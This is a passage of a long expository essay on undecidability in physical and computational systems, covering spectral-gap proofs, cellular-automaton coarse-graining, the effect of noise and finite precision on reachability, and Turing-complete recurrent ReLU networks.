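An earlier way to construct materials with undecidable properties used tiles. In 1966 Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can determine, for every finite set of square tiles with coloured edges, whether copies of them can cover the plane with matching colours. Treating each tile as a possible state of a particle, and giving mismatched neighbours extra energy, turns this into a question about the lowest energy of a material. But encoding larger programs requires more kinds of tile, so d, the number of states per particle, has no upper limit, whereas it is fixed in the theorem of Cubitt and colleagues.

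They encode the machine using an idea that goes back to Richard Feynman. If ψ_t is the state of a computation at step t, suitable interactions have the ground state

(1/√T) Σ |t⟩|ψ_t⟩, with t running from 0 to T − 1,

which holds all T steps in superposition, each with a label for its time. An extra term raises the energy if the machine reaches its halting state. The lowest energy then depends on whether the machine halts.

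With d fixed, only a finite number of matrix entries describe the interactions, so the input must be encoded in the digits of one of them. The encoded computation begins with quantum phase estimation, which reads these digits and writes them on the tape of a universal machine. Aaronson, in *Ask an unbounded question, get an uncomputable answer*, points out that only this step uses quantum mechanics. If the interactions were deterministic classical constraints, a fixed d would allow only finitely many of them, and a table could list all the answers.

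Another difficulty is that the energy penalty for halting shrinks as the computation gets longer, so on its own it would vanish in an infinite lattice. Cubitt and colleagues solve this with a tiling discovered by Raphael Robinson, which never repeats but contains squares of every size that is a power of 4. A copy of the same machine runs along the top edge of every square. If the machine halts, it halts on every large enough square, and the number of these squares grows in proportion to the area. Defects in the tiling could disable some copies, but each defect also adds energy, and the total energy still grows with the area.

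The last step turns this energy difference into a difference in the gap. Cubitt and colleagues combine the machine with a gapless system and add a separate state of energy 0. If the machine halts, its energy rises without limit, so the added state alone has the lowest energy, with a gap of at least 1 above it. If the machine runs forever, its energy stays at or below 0, and the gapless system's continuous band lies at the lowest energies, so there is no gap.

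*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar theorem for chains of particles. A row of tiles can repeat as soon as one tile occurs twice, so no set of tiles can force a non-repeating pattern like Robinson's in one dimension. The proof instead uses markers to divide the chain into segments, each containing a copy of the machine. Each segment lowers the energy slightly, and shorter segments lower it more. But if the machine runs out of room before halting, an energy penalty outweighs this reduction.

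If the machine never halts, every segment incurs the penalty, and a simple gapped system added to the construction has the lowest energy. If the machine halts, the lowest-energy arrangement divides the chain into segments just long enough for it to finish. Each segment lowers the energy by a small fixed amount, so in a long enough chain a continuous band of energies falls below the energy of the gapped system. The chain is therefore gapless if the machine halts and gapped if it doesn't, which is the reverse of the result in two dimensions.

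| Construction | Machine halts | Machine runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions (Cubitt and colleagues) | gapped | gapless |
| One dimension (Bausch and colleagues) | gapless | gapped |

In the two-dimensional family, halting corresponds to being gapped. Halting is semi-decidable but running forever is not, so being gapped is semi-decidable and being gapless is not. Cubitt and colleagues note that their method can also produce two-dimensional systems with the opposite behaviour. So for two-dimensional systems in general, no procedure can confirm every gapped case, and none can confirm every gapless case.

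### Thermalisation and limit sets

The spectral gap describes a material near its lowest energy, but undecidability also arises in systems that change over time. An isolated system thermalises if its measurable properties settle at their equilibrium values, as when hot and cold water mix and become lukewarm. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved thermalisation undecidable in 2021, even for a one-dimensional chain in which only neighbours interact. The uncomputable quantity is the long-run average of a measurement, which may itself be an average over all the sites in the chain, so averaging over both space and time does not guarantee a computable result.

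Jarkko Kari proved a counterpart of Rice's theorem for cellular automata. An automaton's limit set consists of the configurations that can still occur after arbitrarily many steps. Kari showed that, for any non-trivial property of limit sets, no algorithm can decide from an arbitrary automaton's rule whether its limit set has that property. The rule varies between instances of this problem, whereas the Ising construction can use a single universal rule and vary only the starting row.

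### Do these results refute reductionism?

Gu and colleagues conclude that their theorem contradicts a common form of reductionism, which holds that the fundamental science of a material is finding how its parts interact and the rest is working out the consequences. They argue that any law governing an undecidable bulk property must be logically independent of those interactions. Physicists might have to accept some bulk values as axioms, based on experiments or finite simulations. Even a "theory of everything" might therefore not explain all natural phenomena.

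The theorem supports only part of this. For any consistent axioms we choose, some lattices have a magnetisation that we cannot prove from them. The interactions and the boundary field still fully determine the magnetisation, but there is no general method for deriving it. A separate macroscopic law could not supply one either, because any rule that calculated the right magnetisation for every lattice from its interactions and boundary field would solve the halting problem, whether a theorist derived the rule or an experimenter guessed it. New insight could still establish the magnetisation of particular lattices, or reveal laws that relate one measured bulk quantity to another.

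The theorem also does not show that any familiar magnet is among the hard cases, because the family it covers includes specially designed lattices. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many periodic Ising systems are soluble. They suggest that the three-dimensional Ising model may have no exact solution, which would explain why nobody has found one. But the lack of an exact solution would not make the model undecidable, because a quantity with no exact formula may still be computable to any accuracy.

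Similarly, Aaronson points out that the spectral gap theorem leaves open the possibility that a particular problem, such as the mass gap in Yang–Mills theory, is independent of the usual axioms, but gives no evidence that it is. Around 1970, mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in integers. Aaronson says most number theorists barely noticed, and the result did not deter Andrew Wiles from proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Physicists have likewise proved that specific quantum materials are gapped and others gapless.

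The problem may be easier for realistic models than for the ones in these proofs. Aaronson guesses that the two-dimensional construction needs particles with at least tens of thousands of states, and did not know whether the problem is decidable for particles with two states. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians*, say that models from undecidability proofs are often convoluted and do not resemble natural ones. They therefore asked whether requiring more symmetry, as physical models often have, would make the problem decidable. They proved that it remains undecidable when quarter turns of the lattice leave the interactions unchanged, but their proof uses interactions among four particles at a time. The question is still open for interactions between pairs.

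### Predictable descriptions of unpredictable automata

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found evidence that large-scale behaviour can be predictable even when the details are not. In their 2004 paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they tried to find simpler descriptions of the 256 elementary cellular automata, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They published a fuller account in 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

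Their method groups every N neighbouring cells into a "supercell" and uses a projection P to replace each supercell with a single coarse cell. If f_A is the original rule, they look for a coarse rule f_B such that

P(f_A^N(a)) = f_B(P(a))

for every starting row a. Running the original automaton for N steps and then coarse-graining must give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and running the new automaton for one step. They exclude projections that send every pattern to the same state, since these would satisfy the condition but convey nothing.

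Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic. Each 1 is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. With supercells of two, the coarse automaton has three states: 00 is empty road, 11 is a traffic jam, and 01 and 10 are merged into one state for mostly free-flowing traffic. The coarse automaton predicts how the jams develop without following every car. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but it reduces to rule 128 with supercells of three, if a coarse cell is 1 only when all three of its cells are 1. Under rule 128, blocks of 1s shrink at a constant rate.

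Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them made by exchanging left and right or 0 and 1. They suspect they lacked the computing power to find descriptions for these 16.

Only one elementary rule, rule 110, was known to be universal, and its coarse descriptions are less impressive than the total might lead one to expect. Grouping its cells into supercells of six reduces the number of states per cell from 64 to 63, which leaves an automaton with the same long-run complexity. Rule 110 also reduces to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. In this reduction, a coarse cell is 1 only if it represents the pattern 01010. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so a coarse cell can be 1 at the start but never again. The prediction is correct, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call this reduction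 trivial.

They found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. With supercells of two cells, it reduces to a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. The coarse cells record three kinds of persistent structure and leave out the complicated activity around them. Albert and Culik's design left some entries in the rule table unspecified, and the reduction works only if these are filled in so that the cell keeps its current state.

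Whether a coarse description is easier to predict depends on which details it discards. Some differences between patterns have no effect on later behaviour, so ignoring them saves a little work but leaves the long-run questions as hard as before. Rule 110 can be reduced from 64 states to 63 in this way. Other differences may have effects that spread without limit, but the coarse description leaves out all of those effects. Ignoring these differences can turn an undecidable automaton into a decidable one.

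Israeli and Goldenfeld illustrate this with an artificial example. Each cell holds a letter, which evolves by rule 110, and a digit, which evolves by rule 128, and neither affects the other. Predicting the whole system is undecidable, but predicting the digits alone is easy. The digits carry no information about the computation in the letters, so the condition in "Rice's theorem for physical systems" does not hold for them.

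The two sets of results are compatible because they start from different places. Gu and colleagues choose a bulk property, such as magnetisation, and design a lattice in which it depends on a computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld start with an automaton and search for some large-scale property that they can predict. Finding one predictable property does not mean that the property a physicist wants to know is predictable. Coarse-graining can itself be uncomputable. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that Watson and colleagues showed this in 2022 for the renormalisation group, the standard method in physics for moving from small scales to large ones.

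Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost all cellular automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale. The rule table for a supercell is enormous, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so it is far from random. Their evidence is numerical. In samples of 10,000 rules, the share with at least one pattern that stops appearing approached 100% as the supercells grew. However, a missing pattern guarantees only a trivial reduction to rule 0.

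Larger searches are difficult because there are 2^(2^N) possible projections onto two states. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster search to extend the work on elementary rules from supercells of four to seven. They found 56 new reductions from one elementary rule to another, all with supercells of five or six, but they do not know how to prove that a search has found them all.

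## What finite size, finite precision and noise change

Every undecidability theorem about a physical model needs something infinite, such as a magnet with infinitely many atoms or a billiard ball placed with unlimited precision. Real magnets have finitely many atoms, and nobody can place a ball that precisely.

| Construction | What has no limit | What happens if it has one |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machines, the Game of Life, rule 110 | tape squares or cells | The system has finitely many states, so its run must repeat. |
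| Moore's particle, the billiard ball, steady fluid flows | digits in a position | Rounding each position leaves finitely many states. |
| Magnetisation, the spectral gap | size of the lattice | A computer can go through every spin configuration, or calculate the energies from one finite matrix. |

The systems in the first two rows also need unlimited time, but that is not enough on its own.

Rounding also replaces one system with another. The ordinary shift map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. From almost every starting point, the exact path never settles into a repeating cycle. A program that stores 53 binary digits after the point loses one of them at each doubling, so every path reaches 0 within 53 steps and stays there. A proof about the exact map therefore may not hold for the program, and vice versa.

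### The cost of checking a finite system

A deterministic system with n bits of state must repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps, so we can find out whether it ever enters a bad state by running it for that long. This needs only enough memory for the current state and an n-bit count of the steps, but it can take a very long time. For example, if a 64-bit counter starts at zero, goes up by one every nanosecond, and is in a bad state only at its last value, it will pass every test shorter than about 585 years.

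If outside inputs or noise give the system several possible next states, a single run may not reveal every state it can reach. Walter Savitch found a way to check whether one state can lead to another that still needs little memory. A path of at most 2ᵗ steps leads from u to v exactly when, for some midpoint w, there are paths of at most 2ᵗ⁻¹ steps from u to w and from w to v. An algorithm can try every w in turn and use the same memory for both halves. The search is n levels deep and stores a few n-bit states at each level, so it needs roughly n² bits. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) uses this method to show that reachability needs only polynomial space, provided the rule can be computed in polynomial space.

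Reachability is PSPACE-complete for systems of this kind when a short program or circuit specifies the rule. Any problem in PSPACE can be solved by a Turing machine that uses a polynomial number of tape squares. The tape, head position and internal state fit into polynomially many bits, and the machine's table gives a short rule for updating them. The machine accepts its input exactly when this finite system reaches an accepting state. So unless P equals PSPACE, no algorithm can check every such system in polynomial time. Checking reachability would be fast if the input listed every state and transition, but that list could have 2ⁿ entries.

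### Bounded versions of undecidable problems

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe two effects that undecidability can have in finite systems. The finite problem may be hard for some complexity class, and the system's behaviour may change abruptly at an enormous size.

*Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (Klingler, van der Eyden and colleagues, 2022) explains why hardness is so common. A bounded version of a problem adds a number n to each instance. For example, "Does this program halt?" becomes "Does it halt within n steps?" The original answer must be "yes" exactly when the bounded answer is "yes" for some n, and a "yes" for n must remain a "yes" for n + 1.

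The main example is the Post correspondence problem. Each domino has one word on its top half and another on its bottom half. The problem is to decide whether dominoes from a given finite set, with as many copies of each as we like, can be laid in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. This is undecidable because the dominoes can be designed so that any matching row spells out a complete run of a Turing machine. The bounded version limits the number of dominoes in the row. A machine that halts within n steps gives a match of at most (n + 1)(n + 2) dominoes, so the reduction that proves the unbounded problem undecidable also proves the bounded one NP-hard.

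Klingler and colleagues prove that this works in general if the reduction runs in polynomial time and increases the smallest sufficient n at most polynomially. They start from machines that can choose between several moves, because the bounded halting problem for an ordinary machine is easy to solve by running the machine for n steps. Their other examples include tiling, the lowest energy of a lattice, and whether some product of given matrices is zero.

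These results assume that the bound n is written as a string of n ones, which makes the input long and so allows the algorithm more time. If the bound is written in binary, most of these problems become NEXP-hard, and so provably intractable.

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues give examples from quantum physics. In one, a matrix product operator compactly describes an operator on a chain of particles. The operator must be positive semidefinite to represent a quantum state, and testing this is NP-hard for a finite chain. In another, the lattice is infinite and the interactions are fixed, but the lowest energy per particle is calculated only to a given number of bits. This is hard for the class FEXP^NEXP, the functions that an exponential-time algorithm can compute if it can also consult a device that answers NEXP questions. There is no general theorem yet for deriving the complexity class of a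 finite problem from the undecidability of the infinite one.

### Changes at an enormous size

In *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions*, Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2015) designed materials that seem to be one kind until they reach a certain size, then become another. Each material is a square lattice of particles with d possible states, and the same interactions repeat across the lattice. On lattices up to N × N, the ground state is classical, with every particle in a definite state. On larger lattices, it is that of the toric code, a standard model of a highly entangled quantum material.

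| States per particle, d | Side of the threshold lattice, N |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ |

The construction combines a toric code with a classical tiling and assigns extra energy to any mixture of the two. The tiling has the lower energy as long as it fits the lattice without a penalty. For d = 7, different rows of the pattern repeat every 4, 3 and 7 tiles, so the whole pattern repeats every 84 tiles. The interactions penalise one local arrangement that occurs exactly once in each period. Once the lattice is large enough to contain that arrangement, the penalty raises the tiling's energy above the toric code's.

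For d = 9 and above, the largest thresholds come from a tiling that contains a "busy beaver", the Turing machine with a given number of states that runs longest before halting. When it halts, the tiling can't continue without a penalty. Busy beaver running times grow faster than any computable function, and so do the thresholds. The figure for d = 10 is a lower bound, based on the longest-running six-state machine known at the time. Researchers have since found six-state machines that run far longer.

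A physicist who studied only lattices below the threshold size would see no sign of the change. The spectral gap stays constant up to the threshold, and the interactions contain no tiny term that slowly accumulates. The effect also persists at low temperatures. Bausch and colleagues think it unlikely that the materials physicists usually simulate behave like this, and extrapolation from small lattices has often worked well. But simulations of heavy quarks, for example, use lattices of about 96³ × 192 points, and that size alone can't rule out a change on larger lattices.

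Suppose a computable function gave, for every system in some family, a size beyond which the system's behaviour no longer changes. We could then find each system's behaviour at infinite size by checking it at that finite size. If the infinite-size question is undecidable for the family, no such function exists. Small tests can still be good evidence about a particular system, but only if there is some further reason to think it behaves the same way at larger sizes.

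The same problem arises for language models tested on short inputs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no computable test length is always enough for idealised transformers, but that an exponential length is enough at fixed precision. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also gives a bound for fixed precision.

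### Robust reachability

Many people who work on verification have suspected that undecidability disappears in any realistic, noisy system. The idea is that even a tiny error destroys the fine digits where a universal system in a bounded space stores its tape. Bournez and Campagnolo (2009), in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, call this suspicion a "folklore conjecture" and review evidence on both sides.

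To make this precise, let f be the rule of a system and ε > 0 a noise level. The perturbed system allows any sequence of states in which each xₜ₊₁ lies within ε of f(xₜ). The errors need not be random and may be the worst possible ones. There are then three kinds of reachability:

- R(x, y) means that the exact system goes from x to y.
- R_ε(x, y) means that the system can go from x to y with noise ε.
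- R_ω(x, y) means that R_ε(x, y) holds for every ε > 0, however small.

If R(x, y) holds, so does R_ω(x, y). A system is robust if the two always agree. They disagree when the exact system never reaches y from x but arbitrarily small errors could take it there.

Blanc and Bournez prove that reachability is decidable for any robust system in a closed box if its rule is computable and Lipschitz. A rule is Lipschitz if one step multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed constant. Their result extends one from 2001 by Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani. The algorithm in the proof runs two searches in parallel.

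The first search simulates the exact system from x and stops if it reaches y.

The second search looks for a proof that y is unreachable. It covers the box with finitely many small balls of radius less than δ. It draws an arrow from each ball, with centre c, to every ball that comes within (L + 1)δ of f(c). Any point in the first ball is within δ of c, so the rule takes it to within Lδ of f(c), and noise of size δ can move it by at most another δ. The arrows therefore include every step the system can take with noise δ. If no route along the arrows leads from x to y, then y is unreachable. Otherwise, the algorithm halves δ and tries again.

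The arrows may allow some routes that the exact system cannot take. But if δ is less than ε/(2L + 2), every route along the arrows is possible for the system with noise ε. If the system is robust and y is unreachable, y is still unreachable with some noise ε > 0, so a fine enough grid has no route to y. So one of the two searches must stop.

The theorem implies that a universal system of this kind cannot be robust. To show why, Blanc and Bournez describe a perturbed Turing machine, in which noise can rewrite any symbol more than n squares from the head. If the machine halts, it visits only finitely many squares, so this noise has no effect once n is large enough. If it runs forever over more and more tape, it eventually reaches squares that the noise has rewritten, which may lead it to accept.

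Replacing R with R_ω does not remove undecidability from systems that are not robust. For any machine M, Asarin and Bouajjani construct another machine that, under arbitrarily small noise, can accept exactly the inputs that M does not accept. An algorithm can confirm every case in which y is reachable in the exact system, whereas for R_ω it can instead confirm every case in which y is unreachable.

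### Why hardness survives noise

A system is polynomially robust if, for some polynomial p, noise of size 2^−p(n) never changes the answer to a reachability question about points that take n bits to write down. Blanc and Bournez prove that reachability for such a system is in PSPACE if its rule is also Lipschitz and computable in polynomial time. The grid has exponentially many balls, but each can be described in polynomially many bits, so Savitch's method can search the grid in polynomial space. They also define a kind of robustness that limits the length of paths, which puts reachability in P.

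*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the PSPACE bound cannot be much improved, because reachability is PSPACE-complete even for polynomially robust systems whose rules use only addition, subtraction, division by 2 or 3, and the smooth function tanh. Blanc also proves versions for real-valued inputs and for continuous time.

The proof embeds a Turing machine that uses at most S tape squares. It writes the tape in base 4, using the digits 1 and 3 for symbols and 0 for blanks, so any two different configurations are at least 4^−(S+1) apart. Each head move multiplies the error in one half of the tape by four and divides the error in the other half by four. Because the head stays within S squares, its moves can multiply an error by at most 4^S overall. The machine also stops within exponentially many steps, which limits how many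 errors can accumulate. Blanc calculates that about nine bits of precision per tape square, plus a constant, keep the noisy path close enough to the correct configuration.

If S has no limit, the smallest gap between configurations shrinks to zero, so any fixed amount of noise is too large for some computations. Noise therefore removes the undecidability but leaves the PSPACE-hardness.

### Random noise and long-run statistics

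Random noise raises the separate question of how much time a system spends in each region in the long run. An invariant measure describes this as a probability distribution that stays the same from one step to the next. Without noise, such a measure may be impossible to compute, and in some computable one-dimensional systems every invariant measure is uncomputable.

*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2018) proves that noise changes this. Its first theorem concerns a computable system in a closed, bounded region of finite-dimensional space, where noise moves the state to a random point within distance ε after each step. For almost every ε, all the system's ergodic measures (invariant measures that cannot be split into simpler ones) are computable, though this may fail at exceptional noise levels.

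They also show that the calculation can be fast. With Gaussian noise and a sufficiently well-behaved rule, there is only one invariant measure, and the time needed to compute it grows polynomially with the number of digits required, with constants that depend on the system and the noise level. Noise makes the state at a particular time harder to predict, but it erases the fine details in which a universal system would store a long computation. Braverman and colleagues compare this with weather forecasters, who may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a good distribution of temperatures for next September.

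The difficulty of computing a noisy system's long-run statistics depends on how much memory the system retains despite the noise. Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2018), in *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, study systems on an interval with Gaussian noise of size ε. For suitable rules, the space needed to calculate the long-run distribution to within δ is polynomial in log(1/ε) + log log(1/δ), and they prove this bound is optimal up to polynomial factors. Noise of one part in a million leaves about a million distinguishable positions, or 20 bits of memory. But a system with 1,000 such variables has about 20,000 bits, and a grid with the same resolution would need 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ cells.

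Other kinds of random noise have similar effects. Bournez and Campagnolo report a theorem by Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen that bounded noise reduces many analog computers to the power of finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. Gaussian noise weakens them further, so their answers can depend only on a limited number of the most recent input symbols.

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues give the example of non-local games, in which two players who cannot communicate answer a referee's questions and may share entangled particles. Approximating the players' best chance of winning is undecidable. If they share only copies of one state with a fixed amount of noise, the problem is in NEXP, and therefore decidable, however many copies they share. It is still unknown which other undecidability results hold under the kinds of noise found in nature.

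### Systems that stay undecidable despite noise

The folklore conjecture fails under some definitions of robustness. Bournez and Campagnolo report work by Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. One definition, first used for timed automata (finite automata with clocks), requires a system that accepts one path to accept all sufficiently similar paths. Henzinger and Raskin proved in 2000 that the main undecidability results for hybrid systems still hold under this requirement. They also showed that safety remains undecidable when the transition relation is open, which means that if a step is allowed, so are all sufficiently similar steps. An open relation leaves some room for error around every step but sets no minimum, so the room can keep shrinking as a computation needs finer distinctions.

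A system can also escape the conjecture if its variables can grow without limit. Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu showed that polynomial differential equations can simulate any Turing machine even when small errors disturb both the equations and the starting point. The equations store the machine's tape in whole numbers, which are always at least 1 apart, so the system can round off small errors before they build up. However, these numbers grow as the tape gets longer.

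Real computers correct errors by using more hardware. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas note that an ordinary computer with unlimited storage would be both robust and universal but would need infinitely many dimensions. They conjecture that uncomputable behaviour is never robust in finitely many dimensions. The differential equations just described suggest that the conjecture must also limit the size of the variables.

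Péter Gács proved that cellular automata can compute reliably even if every cell has a small chance of error at every step. The three-dimensional version, which Gács published with John Reif in 1988, replaces each cell of a one-dimensional automaton with a plane of copies. At each step, the copies first vote within their plane, then apply the original rule across neighbouring planes. The vote uses a rule invented by Andrei Toom, in which each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Under this rule, an island of wrong cells shrinks from its north-eastern corner until it disappears.

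If the error rate is low enough and the planes are infinite, each cell is very likely to be correct at any given time, however long the computation has run. Undecidability therefore persists despite the noise. Suppose a machine sends a permanent signal to a certain cell when it halts. If the machine halts, the probability that the cell shows the signal will at some point be above 2/3, and otherwise it will always be below 1/3. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem.

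A finite plane eventually loses its data, because enough errors occur together to outvote the correct cells. Larger planes last much longer, but a computation of unlimited length needs unlimited volume. Gács also showed that one dimension is enough, using a much more complicated design in which blocks of cells act as the cells of a larger, more reliable automaton. Those cells form blocks in turn, and so on without end.

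### Can we check whether a system is robust?

Robustness for a single pair of points x and y means that R(x, y) and R_ω(x, y) agree. This property is semi-decidable because, if they agree, either the simulation or the grid search will eventually stop and confirm it.

Whether a pair is robust is undecidable for the whole class of computable Lipschitz systems. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a pair (x, y) is robust. If the pair is robust, the two searches determine whether y is reachable. If it isn't, R_ω(x, y) holds but R(x, y) does not, so the exact system never reaches y. We could therefore decide reachability for every pair, which is impossible because Turing machines can be embedded in systems of this class. Checking that a whole system is robust is harder still, because there are infinitely many pairs and no finite number of successful checks covers them all.

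An engineer can avoid the question by choosing a tolerance ε in advance and checking a single grid with δ below ε/(2L + 2). Suppose y is a bad state. If the grid has no route to y, the system never reaches y, even with noise δ. If the grid has a route, noise of size ε could take the system to y. The exact system may still be safe in that case, but the system's safety depends on keeping errors below ε.

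## Neural networks applied repeatedly to their own output

A neural network that takes its own output as its next input is a dynamical system, like Moore's particle or the billiard ball. If its numbers have unlimited precision, it can simulate any Turing machine by storing the machine's tape in their digits, so questions about its long-run behaviour can be undecidable.

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a ReLU network, a common type, each neuron computes

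ReLU(a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

The inputs x₁, …, xₘ come from the previous layer, and training sets the weights aᵢ and the bias b. The width of a network is the number of neurons per layer, and its depth is the number of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with the three neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Adding the first two outputs and subtracting the third gives the larger of x₁ and x₂.

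A feedforward network sends its input through the layers once and stops. An algorithm can decide whether any input in a given box leads to a forbidden output. Each neuron is either on (its sum is positive) or off, so there are finitely many on–off patterns. Within one pattern the network is a linear formula, so the algorithm can check each pattern by solving a set of linear inequalities.

The number of patterns has no limit if we apply a network N again and again:

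xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ).

Systems of this form occur in several places:

- A recurrent network updates an internal state at every step. Once its input has ended, each new state depends only on the last one.
- A neural controller reads the state of a vehicle or machine and chooses an action, which changes the state that it reads next. Here N stands for one full round, including the vehicle's response.
- In a neural differential equation, a network f gives the rate of change of x. A computer solves the equation in steps, and the simplest method sets xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h f(xₖ) for a small step size h.

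### Storing a tape in one number

In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that neurons with only two possible values can act as logic gates. A fixed number of these neurons has finitely many states, so it cannot simulate every Turing machine. Jordan Pollack later described a universal network that stored unlimited information in the values of its neurons, but it had to multiply these values together. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, proved that weighted sums are enough. Their neurons clip each sum to the range from 0 to 1, using the function

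σ(z) = 0 if z < 0, z if 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, and 1 if z > 1.

Two ReLU neurons can do the same, since σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

The 1991 construction used stacks that hold only one kind of symbol. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, replaced it with a faster one that stores a string of 0s and 1s as a number in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1. The tape 1, 0, 1 therefore has the digits 3, 1, 3 and becomes

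q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

Multiplying by 4 gives 55/16, or 3 + 7/16, so the first digit is 3. Subtracting 3 leaves 7/16 = 1/4 + 3/16, which encodes the remaining tape symbols, 0 and 1. Each operation on the tape needs only a weighted sum and sometimes σ.

| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the first symbol | σ(4q − 2) | σ(23/16) = 1 |
| Remove the first symbol s | 4q − 2s − 1 | 55/16 − 3 = 7/16 |
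| Put a symbol s in front | q/4 + s/2 + 1/4 | 7/64 + 3/4 = 55/64 |
| Test whether anything is left | σ(4q) | σ(55/16) = 1 |

Encoding the bits in base 4 with digits 1 and 3 lets the network read the first digit with a continuous function. A code that starts with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The function σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 in the gap between them, where there are no codes. In ordinary binary, numbers just below 1/2 start with 0 and those just above it start with 1, so the output would have to jump at 1/2, which no network of this kind can do.

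Two such numbers describe a Turing machine's tape, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for the rest. To write a symbol and move right, the network removes the first symbol from the right-hand number and puts the new symbol in front of the left-hand one. The machine's internal state determines which operation the network performs. The neurons can't multiply q by a control bit c to select the operation, but a clipped sum has the same effect: σ(q + c − 1) is q if c = 1 and 0 if c = 0.

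The resulting network takes four steps for each step of the Turing machine, plus the time to read the input. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine, and called this estimate very conservative. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) implements their encoding.

No algorithm can therefore decide, for every network of this kind, whether a particular neuron ever takes the value 1. It is also undecidable whether a network started from a given state ever settles at an equilibrium. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that the second result matters for networks used as memories, where the starting state is a pattern to recognise and the final state is the answer. If the neurons can only be on or off, both questions are decidable.

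### Inputs that do not encode a tape

Engineers usually want to verify a network for a whole region of inputs rather than one starting point, such as the box of images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Almost no point in such a box is a valid code, because valid codes use only the base-4 digits 1 and 3. A network built to simulate a Turing machine might do anything from the other points, including reaching the bad region for reasons unrelated to the machine.

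Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a continuous map cannot solve this problem by sending every point of the box to a valid code, unless it sends them all to the same one. If two points had different codes, moving gradually from one point to the other would move the output continuously from the first code to the second. But any two valid codes are separated by a gap that contains none, so some points along the way would get invalid outputs. ReLU networks are continuous, so they have the same limitation.

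Their network instead detects invalid inputs. It has width 4 and acts on four numbers between 0 and 1:

- x₁ holds the tape to the left of the head;
- x₂ holds the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape;
- x₃ is working space;
- x₄ is a flag, which starts at 0.

At the start of each iteration, the network tests the leading digits of the two tapes with the function

err(y) = max(0, 1 − y) + max(0, ½ − |y − 5/2|),

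where y is four times the number it is testing. This function is 0 when y lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, which means that the leading digit is valid, and positive for all other values of y from 0 to 4. A similar test checks the internal state. The network then replaces x₄ with the larger of x₄ and the biggest error it has found, so the flag can rise but never fall. Only after this check does it simulate a step of the machine.

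Bournez and colleagues work through two inputs. If x₁ = 1/3, every base-4 digit is 1 and 4x₁ = 4/3. The error is 0 at this step and, if the rest of the input is also valid, at every later step. If x₁ = 1/8, the digits are 0 and 2 and 4x₁ = 1/2. The error is then 1/2, so the flag x₄ rises to 1/2 and stays at least that high. The bad region contains only points with x₄ = 0, so this input can never reach it, whatever the rest of the network does.

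A finite ReLU network cannot check all the digits at once, because the points where its output is 0 form finitely many flat-sided pieces, while the valid codes are infinitely many separate points. It doesn't need to, because the simulation moves new digits to the front as it runs. The flag may miss an invalid digit that the machine never reads, but such a digit has no effect on the run.

### How the time limit changes the problem

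With this flag, some point in the starting region leads to the bad region if and only if the Turing machine accepts some tape. Bournez and colleagues use this equivalence to classify the reachability problem for width-4 networks, which is to decide whether any point in one box leads to another box within T steps.

| Time limit T | Complexity |
|---|---|
| written in unary, as a string of T ones | NP-complete |
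| written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable, but semi-decidable |

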